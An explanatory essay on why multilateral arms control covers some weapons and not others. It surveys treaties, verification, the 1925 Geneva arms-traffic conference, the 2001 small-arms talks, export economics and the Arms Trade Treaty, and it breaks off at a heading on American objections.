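# Why multilateral control covers some weapons and not others, and what this suggests for general-purpose AI

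## What multilateral control is and which weapons it covers

Multilateral control of weapons means that several states agree to ban a weapon, limit its numbers, restrict its transfer or report on it to one another. They do this through treaties or through informal arrangements between exporting governments. The treaties, arrangements and bodies that govern one class of weapon are called a regime. Governments usually divide weapons into weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms, which are all the rest, from rifles and landmines to tanks, combat aircraft and warships.

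Treaties cover weapons to different degrees, depending on what they forbid, to whom, and whether anyone checks compliance. A state in the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines may not own such mines at all, apart from a few for training. A state that has joined only the older protocol on mines may own as many as it likes, but has to follow rules on how it lays them. A state outside both is bound only by the general laws of war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids nuclear weapons to most of its members but not to five of them, and it doesn't limit how many those five may have.

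### Five forms of control

The strictest form of multilateral control is a ban on possession. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile the weapon, and those that own it must destroy it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying all declared chemical stockpiles in 2023, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

A ban on using a weapon does not stop states from stockpiling it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but does not prohibit making them. Many states joined while reserving the right to retaliate in kind, so for decades the protocol worked as a ban on first use while states kept large arsenals. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) also mostly restricts use. It has separate protocols on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons and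 blinding lasers, and another on clearing unexploded munitions.

Numerical limits let states keep a weapon but cap how many they can have. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited each of the two Cold War blocs to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and also capped their armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

Restrictions on transfer govern who may sell or give what to whom, but let existing owners keep what they have. They include the Arms Trade Treaty and the work of supplier groups, which are informal clubs of exporting states that coordinate their national export controls. UN arms embargoes also restrict transfer, but they target a particular recipient rather than a particular weapon. SIPRI counts 14 such embargoes in force during 2025.

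The lightest form of multilateral control is a transparency-only regime, in which states disclose what they hold, trade or do but accept no limits on it. The UN Register of Conventional Arms is one example.

Real agreements mix these forms. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans possession, restricts some trade with non-members and requires declarations from the chemical industry.

### The main instruments

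The table lists the main instruments. The totals for the chemical and biological conventions are SIPRI's figures for the end of 2025. For the Arms Trade Treaty, *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites UN records that show 143 signatories, 25 of which have yet to ratify, leaving 118 full members. Totals marked "about" are rounded because states continue to join and leave.

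| Instrument | Weapon | Form of control | Membership | Does anyone verify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear | Ban on possession for all members but five; restriction on transfer | About 190; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined | Yes: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in the members without nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological and toxin | Ban on possession | 190 | No |
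| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Chemical | Ban on possession and use | 193 | Yes: the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| CCW and its protocols (1981) | Mines, incendiaries, blinding lasers and others | Mostly bans and limits on use | About 130; each member chooses its protocols | No |
| Ottawa Convention (1997) | Anti-personnel mines | Ban on possession and use | About 160, after five European withdrawals | No inspectorate; members report on themselves |
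| Oslo Convention (2008) | Cluster munitions | Ban on possession and use | About 110, after Lithuania's withdrawal | No inspectorate; members report on themselves |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Conventional arms, from small arms to warships | Restriction on transfer; reporting | 118 | No; members report on themselves |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms (1991) | Major conventional arms | Reporting only | Open to all UN members; voluntary | No |
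| CFE Treaty (1990) | Five classes of heavy weapon, in Europe only | Numerical limit | 30 at its height; Russia left in 2023 and NATO members suspended it | Formerly, by the members themselves |
| Supplier groups (Nuclear Suppliers Group, Australia Group, Missile Technology Control Regime, Wassenaar Arrangement) | Nuclear; chemical and biological; missiles; conventional arms | Restriction on transfer, not legally binding | About 35 to 50 states each | No |

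Only two of the instruments in the table have a standing international inspectorate, and both concern WMD. Wide membership does not guarantee verification. The biological convention has almost as many members as the chemical one but no inspectors. A treaty can also remain in force without working. SIPRI still lists the CFE Treaty among the agreements in force on 1 January 2026, although its largest military power has left and the NATO members no longer apply it. Self-reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty has declined too. According to SIPRI, members filed 77 per cent of the annual reports due for 2019 and 68 per cent of those due for 2024.

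### The weapons that do most of the killing

SIPRI puts deaths from armed conflict in 2025 at about 238,000. It does not break this figure down by weapon, but the only suspected uses of WMD that year were alleged chemical attacks in Sudan and Ukraine. In Ukraine, OPCW visits confirmed the presence of a riot control agent at battlefield sites. Conventional arms must therefore have caused nearly all of these deaths.

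No global treaty limits how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships or missiles states may hold. The CFE ceilings applied only to Europe, and a smaller 1996 agreement caps heavy weapons in part of the former Yugoslavia. Neither agreement covered warships, and nothing comparable exists for Asia, the Middle East or Africa. Plesch and Hazarika (2026), in *Developing New Mechanisms for Disarmament*, observe that no dedicated multilateral process deals with these weapons systematically. SIPRI also finds no binding instrument devoted to armed drones, and the existing codes and supplier groups cover only some of the drones that armies now use.

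This mismatch predates the Arms Trade Treaty. In 2006, Kimball's *Anything but Conventional* contrasted the legally binding treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons with the lack of any treaty on conventional arms exports, though those exports did more harm from day to day. Giving priority to WMD is defensible, because a nuclear war could kill more people in an afternoon than decades of conventional fighting, and it is reasonable to work hardest on the worst case. But this doesn't explain why there are almost no limits on other weapons, or why about 160 states have given up anti-personnel mines while none has accepted a worldwide ceiling on tanks.

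### How WMD became a separate category

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. The Archbishop of Canterbury used it in December 1937 when speaking of the wars in Spain and China, where the new horror was the bombing of cities with what we now call conventional weapons. It entered diplomacy in November 1945, when the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission to eliminate atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". The UN General Assembly created the commission in January 1946 with its first resolution, which repeated those words.

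A year later the Security Council set up a second commission, for conventional armaments, and told it not to deal with the weapons assigned to the first. To separate the two remits, the second commission defined WMD in August 1948 as atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. All other weapons counted as conventional. The boundary therefore began partly as a way to divide work between two commissions. Both soon deadlocked, but later treaties kept the distinction. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, bars states from placing WMD in orbit, but not conventional weapons.

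By the 1990s, researchers as well as policymakers treated different groups of weapons separately. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA took charge of Iraq's nuclear programme, a special UN commission dealt with its chemical and biological weapons, and the UN created a register of conventional arms in response to its conventional build-up. *Bridging the Weapons Gap* (Sislin, 1997) uses this example in examining six reasons that scholars and officials give for treating the groups separately.

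Three of the reasons concern the weapons themselves. WMD kill more people than conventional arms do, faster and less selectively. Their spread is considered illegitimate, whereas the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence that presupposes some arms. Conventional arms sales can also bring alliances, income and stability, while the spread of WMD brings mostly danger. The other three reasons concern policy and research. Governments manage the conventional arms trade but try to prevent the spread of WMD. Researchers use different theories and data for each. And concern about WMD extends to what scientists know, while concern about conventional arms covers only the hardware.

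Sislin found counterexamples to the first four reasons. Mines kill indiscriminately, and at the time they killed or injured roughly 15,000 people a year, at least 80 per cent of them civilians. Governments had banned some conventional weapons and had in practice tolerated nuclear arsenals in India, Israel and Pakistan. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to rule out nuclear use when a state's survival was at stake. Sislin did accept that the weapons differ in how quickly they destroy, in how people study them and in how much people worry about know-how.

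His case is weakest on destructive power, because it compares a whole integrated force, such as the American one in the 1991 Gulf War, with a single warhead. One warhead can still destroy a city, which no tank can do. His case is stronger on policy. He quotes a remark by John Holum, then head of the US arms control agency, that WMD rank first by the damage they could do, but conventional arms rank first by the damage they actually do. Governments have mostly ranked weapons by the damage they could do.

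### How many agreements anyone checks

The table covers only the best-known instruments. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a broader database at Uppsala University in Sweden, which gives an overview of arms control agreements since 1817. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest, called verified compliance, an inspecting body has rights of access and can confirm what states declare. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody confirms the reports. At the third, members can raise concerns with one another but have no binding procedure. The fourth level has no oversight and is the largest group, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. The paper also counts 17 new agreements with independent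 verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

These numbers are tentative because they come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Programme* (2026) puts attendance at about 60 people, including graduate students. Two other teams at the sprint used the same database, and their totals allow a partial check. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements between 1959 and 2015. That is about a quarter of the 128 agreements, which is consistent with a large share being unverified. If 17 of the 31 date from the 1990s, that decade produced more than half of all verified agreements, which is plausible because the CFE Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) all date from then. But the totals do not confirm the count by decade or the 40 per cent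 figure, both of which come from a single team.

Two details of that tally look doubtful. The word "independent" is wrong for most of the mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues report that the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 cases under bilateral agreements and in 53 per cent of the mechanisms in multilateral ones. The zero for the 2000s also depends on how agreements are coded. The 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone obliges its members to accept IAEA safeguards, and a coder could fairly call that verified. It seems safe to accept a sharp fall after the 1990s, but not an exact zero.

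The third team, Miars, Riley and colleagues, tried to measure how demanding verification is. *Trust but Quantify* (2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on such things as the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I scored 58.69, its successor New START 56.84 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions, and multilateral agreements had less demanding verification than bilateral ones even where the weapons were equally dangerous. The index is crude, since it puts the biological convention, which has no inspectors, slightly above the Antarctic Treaty, which lets its leading members inspect any station at any time. Still, the gap of nearly 40 points between the two START treaties and the biological convention is hard to attribute to the choice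 of weights. Differences near the top mean less, such as the roughly three points between New START and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which scored 53.74.

### Verified control after New START

New START, the treaty near the top of that ranking, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. It was a bilateral treaty, but its two parties, the United States and Russia, own almost 86 per cent of the world's roughly 12,200 nuclear warheads by SIPRI's estimate. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, which ended inspections and notifications, but it continued to observe the warhead limits.

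Russia later offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it got no answer, according to the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which relays Russian state media. The United States wants any new agreement to include China, while Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account. On 20 November 2026 the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, dismissed talk of formal negotiations starting soon, whether bilateral or three-way, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

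No agreement now caps the arsenal of any nuclear-armed state. International inspectors still work under the Chemical Weapons Convention and, through the IAEA, in states that have renounced nuclear weapons. However, the IAEA lost its continuous monitoring in Iran after the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. The UN is continuing preparatory work on verifying nuclear disarmament, and a group of 21 experts is due to start there in January 2027. In the committee vote to create the group, 167 states voted in favour and two, Russia and the United States, voted against.

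### Candidate explanations

Several factors might explain why control is so uneven. States regard arming themselves for defence as a sovereign right and resist outside rules on the weapons they rely on. Governments with large arms industries want to sell abroad, which gives them a reason to keep transfer rules loose. The major producers also have a leading part in writing the rules, and where decisions require consensus, any one of them can block a rule it dislikes. Stigma, a shared judgement that using or owning a weapon is disgraceful, can make a state give up a weapon its army would rather keep. Military usefulness makes control harder, since armies are most willing to give up weapons they no longer need. Verification can fail because the access needed to confirm compliance may also show an adversary where to strike. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, and outsiders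 may be unable to tell one use from the other, or the technology may be so widespread that inspecting it would mean opening much of the armed forces and the economy to inspectors.

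## Sovereignty and the right to self-defence

Governments that resist rules on weapons often appeal to sovereignty, and they use the word for three separate claims. The first is a right to acquire the means of self-defence, which they usually base on Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with allies, against armed attack. The second is a right to decide at home who may own and sell weapons. This claim has more to do with Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The third is a right to keep inspectors out and military information private. The refusal of inspectors relies on an older rule that one state's officials may not act on another's territory without permission.

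A state can give up one of these rights and keep the others. Germany has renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT and admits IAEA inspectors, but it still writes its own gun laws. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have renounced a weapon without admitting any inspectors. None of these rights prevents a state from signing a treaty. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its level of armaments. Sovereignty therefore explains why control needs consent, but it cannot by itself explain why states have agreed to give up gas and not to limit tanks worldwide.

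### The argument from Article 51

Alwishewa, in *Supranational small arms control and the challenges of dichotomization*, quotes a short version of the self-defence argument from 1994. Alan Thomas, a former head of the British government's arms export office, wrote that all countries may defend themselves under Article 51 "and therefore to obtain the means necessary for defence". Britain claimed this right, he added, and would be hypocritical to deny it to others. Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

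1. A state may defend itself against armed attack.
2. The right to defend oneself includes a right to obtain the means that defence requires.
3. Conventional arms are the ordinary means of defence, and no state can defend itself without them.
4. A general ban on conventional arms would therefore be illegitimate.

Article 51 supports only the first step, since it does not mention weapons. The second step is a reasonable inference, because a right of self-defence would be worth little to a state that could not arm itself. However, that right does not oblige anyone to sell arms. The third step holds for conventional arms as a class but not for many individual weapons, since states that gave up anti-personnel mines, for example, still have artillery.

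The argument from self-defence rules out a ban on all conventional arms, which hardly anyone proposes, but leaves room for ceilings, export conditions and compulsory reporting. The members of the CFE Treaty accepted ceilings on their tanks without giving up their right to self-defence.

In practice, governments take the argument much further. According to Alwishewa, they are reluctant to restrict legal exports beyond national licensing and UN embargoes because states have a right to import arms. International agreements on small arms have concentrated on the illicit trade instead, although legal exports feed it. Trade law does not restrict the arms trade either. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade has an exception for national security, and after Czechoslovakia complained in 1949, the agreement's members confirmed that each state judges its own essential security interests.

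The same four-step argument can also be made for weapons that most states have renounced. Many members of the 1925 Geneva Protocol kept gas to deter gas attacks, and nuclear-armed states describe their arsenals as defensive. If the third step refers to nuclear weapons instead of conventional arms, a state with a nuclear-armed rival can claim a right to them. North Korea made such a claim in 2003, when it called its withdrawal from the NPT a measure of self-defence. Anyone who accepts the argument for rifles but rejects it for gas and nuclear warheads needs a further premise that explains why these weapons are different.

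One possible reason that multilateral control covers some weapons and not others is that the right of self-defence extends only to weapons an army can use within the laws of war, above all by sparing civilians. This would exclude a nuclear warhead aimed at a city. It explains the control of gas less well, because an army can release gas over soldiers in open country. It would also exclude many uses of landmines, even though they are conventional weapons.

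Reciprocity may better explain which weapons the right to self-defence protects. On this view, a state has no right to keep a weapon if it could defend itself without it once its rivals had given it up too. This rules out gas, since much of the case for holding it was to deter other states from using it. It would also rule out nuclear weapons if every state disarmed, but the NPT lets five members keep theirs, so some states have renounced a weapon that their rivals still own. States may keep small arms because they need them for policing and for fighting armed groups that no treaty binds.

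Tanks are a harder case. Armies need them partly to stop other tanks, so matching reductions could leave every state about as secure as before. A small country might object that it relies on armour to offset a larger neighbour's infantry, but that is an argument about how many tanks each side should have, which the CFE negotiators settled for two blocs. The reciprocity premise supports keeping conventional arms as a class, but it doesn't give any state a right to unlimited tanks.

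### The arms-traffic conventions of 1919 and 1925

States first tried to regulate the arms trade as a whole after the First World War. David Stone's *Imperialism and sovereignty* (2000) covers the League of Nations' part in this effort, in which both issues arose.

The victors signed the first convention at Saint-Germain in September 1919. Viscount Cecil, a British minister who had worked on its successor, explained it to the House of Lords (Hansard, *HL Deb 14 May 1925 vol 61 cc295-304*, 1925). Members would publish details of their arms trade and sell only to governments or government-authorised buyers. In certain regions, including most of Africa and much of the Middle East, the convention also extended colonial-era agreements that prohibited nearly all trade in arms.

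The United States refused to join the convention. According to Time magazine, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes expressed sympathy with the aim but pointed out that the president could already embargo arms to any country in the Americas. A New Zealand newspaper report in the Papers Past archive adds a commercial and diplomatic objection, that the terms would have stopped American arms sales to any republic, such as Mexico, that had not signed. Without the United States, the other producers let the convention lapse. Cecil thought it useless for four of the five producing countries to bind themselves while the fifth stayed free.

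The League then drafted a replacement and called a conference in Geneva in May 1925. After six weeks the 44 delegations concluded three agreements, including the gas protocol and a new convention on the arms trade (The Trench, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). Under the convention, exporters would need licences, and members would publish statistics showing each consignment's country of origin or destination. Cecil told the Lords that governments would remain entitled to buy arms where they liked. The main purpose was to let the world know what they bought.

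Importing states saw threats to their sovereignty, according to the Indian delegates' report in Qatar Digital Library's *League of Nations, Conference for the Supervision of the International Trade* (1925). The non-producing states would not "humble themselves" by asking a producer's government for permission to buy. The conference therefore made the arms firm apply for the licence, with a signed order from the buyer's government. Its legal committee also held that telling a state what it could do with imported weapons would infringe its sovereignty. This pleased India's delegates because their government, then under British rule, wanted to be free to pass foreign-made weapons on to Afghanistan.

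The conference showed less concern for sovereignty in the special zones. Patrols there could stop a vessel to check its flag papers, and could presume that a ship of "native build and rig" was a native vessel. Persia objected to such searches in the Persian Gulf and withdrew from the conference, which the Indian delegates said caused no sensation. Maiolo and Robson (2025) argue in *The League of Nations* that the League's overriding purpose was to give its leading powers control over the world's resources, weapons and populations. The zones are good evidence for this view. The publicity rules fit it less well because they also covered the great powers' exports, but importers complained about those rules too.

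### Why trade figures expose importers

When a state buys weapons abroad, customs officials record them at the border. If governments publish these records, anyone can add up several years of imports and estimate what the buyer's army holds. The supplier's name also suggests which models the army has and where it must get ammunition. Weapons that a state makes for itself never cross a border, so trade figures omit them. A rule that requires every state to publish its arms trade therefore reveals importers' arsenals but not those of states that make their own weapons. Cecil reported the smaller countries' complaint that the big countries wanted to control other states' purchases while producing for themselves without any publicity or control.

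Arden and Belmar are two invented states. In one year Arden makes 200 artillery pieces, 120 in a state arsenal and 80 in private factories. It sells 40 of the privately made guns to Belmar and keeps the other 160. Belmar makes none and buys from nobody else. What outsiders learn depends on what the two states have to publish.

| Figures published | Belmar's apparent gain | Arden's apparent gain |
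|---|---|---|
| Trade only | 40 | Unknown |
| Trade and private manufacture | 40 | 40 (80 made, 40 exported) |
| Trade and all manufacture | 40 | 160 |

After five years of trade reporting, Belmar's neighbours know that it has bought 200 guns, all from Arden. Arden has added 800 guns to its own forces, but there is no official figure for them. The neighbours can therefore plan an attack around Belmar's real strength, even though Belmar has to guess how strong Arden is.

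Publishing all manufacture would remove this asymmetry, and the American delegate, Theodore Burton, seemed to offer something close to it. According to a report in The Times that Lord Parmoor read to the Lords, Burton said the United States would join a convention compelling producers to publish what they made. But according to a dispatch in the file catalogued as Qatar Digital Library's *Arms Traffic Convention* (1925), he said only that the United States already published statistics on private manufacture, and the writer took him to mean that it did not oppose publicity in principle. Figures on private manufacture alone would leave out whatever state arsenals produced. The president ended the matter by ruling that manufacture was outside the conference's scope.

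The convention needed fourteen ratifications and never entered into force. Several of the ratifications it received were conditional on other states joining, which had also been a problem in 1919. The importers' complaint weakened the convention's appeal but cannot fully explain its failure, because all the delegates, including those from importing states, had accepted publicity in principle.

Delegates at the same conference faced the same complaint about gas. They first considered a ban on exporting chemical weapons, but this would have left only the producers with gas. They answered the complaint by agreeing instead to ban its use in war, a rule that treated makers and buyers alike. Existing revulsion against gas helped the resulting protocol enter into force in 1928.

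For other weapons, reporting on trade had exposed the importers, but treating producers equally would have required them to give up their own claim to keep inspectors out of their factories. A 1934 proposal in the American diplomatic papers published by the Office of the Historian called for publicity on all production, state and private, and for continuous and automatic inspections that would spare only trade secrets and company administration. The League's disarmament conference broke up without adopting a treaty.

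### The 2001 Programme of Action on small arms

All three sovereignty claims came up again in July 2001, at a UN conference in New York on the illicit trade in small arms and light weapons, which range from pistols and rifles to mortars and portable missiles. Krause (2007), in *Small Arms and Light Weapons*, estimates that these weapons kill at least 300,000 people a year, about two-thirds of them outside wars. The conference worked by consensus and ended with a Programme of Action, a political commitment rather than a treaty. The fullest account of the talks comes from the Small Arms Survey (2002), a Geneva research project. Krause was its programme director, so his account is not an independent check on it.

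The United States insisted on removing two subjects from the text, one of which was civilian possession. An early draft asked states only to "seriously consider" prohibiting unrestricted trade in, and private ownership of, small arms designed for military purposes. A softer version made any rules subject to each state's constitution. The American delegation, which included members of the National Rifle Association, rejected both. No government at the conference wanted common international rules on civilian ownership, so the dispute was over whether an international text could mention the subject at all. By opposing any mention, the United States made the strongest form of the claim that states have a right to regulate weapons at home.

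The other subject was transfers to non-state groups. The draft said that exporters would supply small arms only to governments or to entities authorised to buy for them. The Americans objected that this would hinder legal sales to hunters and collectors. John Bolton, the under-secretary of state who led the opposition to the draft, added that it would prevent help for "an oppressed non-state group defending itself from a genocidal government". Bolton's argument extends self-defence beyond Article 51, which concerns states, to people attacked by their own state. If it is right, a rule that only governments may receive arms can leave victims without the means to defend themselves.

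African delegations held out for both paragraphs until about six in the morning on 21 July. They gave way in return for a statement by the conference's president, Camilo Reyes of Colombia, who blamed the failure on the concerns of "one State". The Small Arms Survey thinks this put too little blame on other governments, many of which regularly armed non-state groups and could stay silent because they knew the United States would not yield. Krause lists South Africa with the United States among the states that blocked a ban on such transfers, partly out of concern for liberation movements.

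Other states weakened the text to protect their right to acquire arms. The phrase "excessive and destabilizing accumulation" implied that legal purchases could also do harm, and Arab governments had it removed from the operative measures, though it stayed in the preamble. China, Russia and some non-aligned states resisted strict export criteria. The Arab League and China opposed making transparency a general principle, and the final text has no global transparency measures. African governments had asked suppliers outside Africa to sell only to governments and licensed traders, but did not place the same limit on themselves. The United States, China and the Arab states also blocked any commitment to negotiate binding treaties on tracing weapons or regulating arms brokers.

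The remaining commitments were mostly domestic. Governments agreed to mark each weapon when it is made, keep track of official stocks, control exports by law and act against illegal producers and dealers. They also agreed to help one another with tracing, meet every two years and hold a review conference by 2006. The text never defines small arms, but its preamble reaffirms each state's right to "manufacture, import and retain" them for self-defence and security. The Arms Trade Treaty later included similar language.

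The 2006 review conference ended without an agreed document, and Wisotzki (2022), in *Efforts to curb the proliferation of small arms and light weapons*, judges that the programme is failing to meet expectations. Krause is more positive about its practical effects, reporting more than $600 million in spending on small arms problems since the late 1990s. He says governments used the programme as permission to act on matters it left out. More than sixty national reports on its implementation mention domestic regulation of small arms, even though negotiators had dropped civilian possession from the text. Many governments that insisted on their sovereignty were therefore willing to regulate guns under rules they wrote themselves.

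Commercial interests probably mattered less for small arms than they would for larger weapons. Krause puts the small arms market at about $4 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the trade in major conventional weapons, and finds no country where making or exporting small arms has much effect on the economy.

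## Export interests

EU members issued arms export licences worth nearly €316 billion in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade*. Deliveries lag behind licences, and some orders never go ahead, but a government that tightens its export rules still risks losing a lot of income.

Exports also make a country's own weapons cheaper. Suppose a combat aircraft costs $10 billion to develop and $50 million apiece to build. If the home air force buys 100 and none are exported, it pays $150 million for each. If foreign buyers take another 100 and pay half the development cost, the price falls to $100 million and the home government saves $5 billion. The United States can spread development costs over its own large orders. Medium-sized producers often can't, so without exports they may lose the ability to design their own aircraft.

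Sales also give the supplier influence, because the buyer needs spare parts, ammunition and training for decades and the supplier can withhold them. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (2026), SIPRI's annual fact sheet by George, Djokic and colleagues, reports that in 2021–25 Pakistan got 80 per cent of its imported arms from China, and Japan 95 per cent from the United States. But this influence lasts only while nobody else will sell to the buyer. When the United States held back some deliveries to Egypt after the coup of 2013, Egypt signed large contracts with France and Russia. By 2021–25 France, Germany and Italy were supplying 87 per cent of Egypt's arms imports.

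SIPRI found 66 states exporting major arms in 2021–25 and 162 importing them. The ten largest exporters accounted for 88 per cent of the trade. SIPRI measures the volume of weapons delivered, including military aid, not the money paid.

| Exporter | Share of world exports, 2021–25 (%) | Change in volume since 2016–20 (%) | Largest customer, with its share of the exporter's total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
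| United States | 42 | +27 | Saudi Arabia, 12 |
| France | 9.8 | +21 | India, 24 |
| Russia | 6.8 | −64 | India, 48 |
| Germany | 5.7 | +15 | Ukraine, 24 |
| China | 5.6 | +11 | Pakistan, 61 |
| Italy | 5.1 | +157 | Qatar, 26 |
| Israel | 4.4 | +56 | India, 29 |
| United Kingdom | 3.4 | +13 | Qatar, 31 |
| South Korea | 3.0 | +24 | Poland, 58 |
| Spain | 2.3 | +6.7 | Saudi Arabia, 28 |

### Efrat's survey of governments

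If sales shape policy, we would expect exporting governments to be the ones that resist international rules. *Toward Internationally Regulated Goods* (Efrat 2010) tests this on small arms. It starts from the fact that some trade, such as that in guns, drugs and looted antiquities, does harm outside the exporting country. Countries that cannot stop these goods at their own borders want exporters to control them at the source.

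In his theory, exporters and consumers press a government to oppose regulation, while harm at home and moral concern about harm abroad lead it to support regulation. A government that sells guns and suffers little from them has little reason to want common rules. If such governments are powerful, the rules will be weak. Drug control became strict because the United States wanted it and could press others to accept it. The African governments that most wanted controls on small arms could not exert comparable pressure.

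Efrat interviewed officials from 118 countries, nearly all in New York around the time of the 2006 UN small arms conference. He scored each government's position from 0 to 5. A government scored 0 if it wanted the UN to deal only with the illicit trade, through political commitments and voluntary reports. It scored 5 if it wanted binding rules that also covered legal sales, with a stronger compliance mechanism. China scored 0, the United States and Egypt 1, India 2, and Colombia and Somalia 5.

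Having a state-owned arms exporter lowered the probability of a score of 5 by 29 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9 to 45 points. Privately owned exporters had no statistically significant effect. Democracy and homicide rates had at least as strong an effect as state-owned exporters. Moving from complete autocracy to complete democracy raised the probability from 11 to 63 per cent, and moving from France's homicide rate to Brazil's raised it by 36 points.

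The result for state-owned firms is fairly weak. It was significant only at the 10 per cent level when Efrat measured harm by homicide rates instead of refugee numbers, which cut the sample to 94 countries. He also relied on stated preferences, usually from one official per country, and officials can support a rule in an interview without having to act on it. Still, the contrast between state and private firms suggests that revenue alone does not decide policy. Austria's government scored 5 even though its private arms makers objected to regulation, and Efrat puts more weight on gun owners than on gun manufacturers in explaining American policy. But small arms are a weak test of commercial pressure because the trade involves so little money.

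### The American–Soviet talks of 1977–78

An earlier attempt to limit sales of larger weapons failed more because of concerns about political influence than about income. In May 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would treat arms sales as an exceptional tool of foreign policy, and he set a yearly ceiling on sales to most countries outside its main alliances. If the United States had cut sales alone, competitors would have taken the orders. West European governments would not commit to limits before the Soviet Union did, so Carter approached Moscow.

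The United States and the Soviet Union held four rounds of talks on limiting arms sales between December 1977 and December 1978. By the third round they had outlined common criteria for which buyers and types of arms to allow, and they then had to apply these to particular regions. The Americans proposed Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, where they had few important customers. The Soviet side wanted to add regions on its own borders, which would have brought in Iran, South Korea and China. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, feared that discussing these regions would alarm the Shah of Iran and disrupt the opening of full relations with China. The American delegation went to the last round in Mexico City with orders not to discuss them, and the talks never resumed.

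Both sides accepted restraint in general with little difficulty, but they disagreed once it affected particular friendly states. Efrat quotes an older judgement that "arms sales are foreign policy writ large", which fits this episode.

### How states agreed the Arms Trade Treaty

International Law Blog's *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2015) traces the modern push for a binding agreement to the discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, that all five permanent members of the Security Council had armed Iraq. Campaigners and Nobel laureates promoted a treaty through the 1990s, and Britain took up the idea in the 2000s. In December 2006 the General Assembly voted to begin work on one, with only the United States voting against. The Obama administration reversed this position in 2009, on condition that the negotiating conference worked by consensus.

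The first conference, in July 2012, ended without a text after the United States, then Russia and others, asked for more time. At the second, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final draft. Supporters then took the draft to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough. The Assembly adopted it on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. According to the ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status*, Angola and Cape Verde later said they had meant to vote in favour, which would make the count 156 to 3, with 22 abstentions. China, Russia, India, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were among the states that abstained. The treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014.

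Negotiators had already dropped an important rule, a ban on transfers to non-state groups, to keep the United States, the largest exporter, involved. The United States had resisted such a ban since the small arms talks of 2001. India wanted the ban, and the treaty's promoters accepted that leaving it out would probably lose them India's support.

### What the treaty requires

The treaty covers tanks, armoured vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Exporters must apply the same tests to ammunition and parts, but the treaty's other duties, such as record-keeping, do not extend to them.

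Article 6 bars a member outright from authorising a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or another of its treaty obligations. The member also may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes.

Article 7 applies to exports that pass this first test. Suppose a member wants to sell howitzers to a government that is fighting rebels. Its officials have no proof of planned war crimes, so Article 6 does not stop the sale. They must then judge whether the howitzers would support or undermine peace and security, and whether the buyer could use them to commit serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. They must also consider the risk of terrorism, organised crime and violence against women and children. Next they look for ways to reduce these risks, such as having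 the buyer promise where it will use the howitzers. If an "overriding risk" of harm remains, they must refuse the licence.

The treaty does not define "overriding". New Zealand declared that it would read the word as "substantial", which would stop any sale with a serious danger of misuse. Another reading lets the exporter weigh that danger against the benefits to peace and security. Under this reading, the howitzer sale can go ahead even if misuse is likely, provided the exporter believes the buyer's defeat would be worse. The exporter makes this judgement itself, and no international body can overrule it. The treaty also protects existing business, since members may not cite it as grounds for cancelling contracts under defence cooperation agreements.

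### American objections

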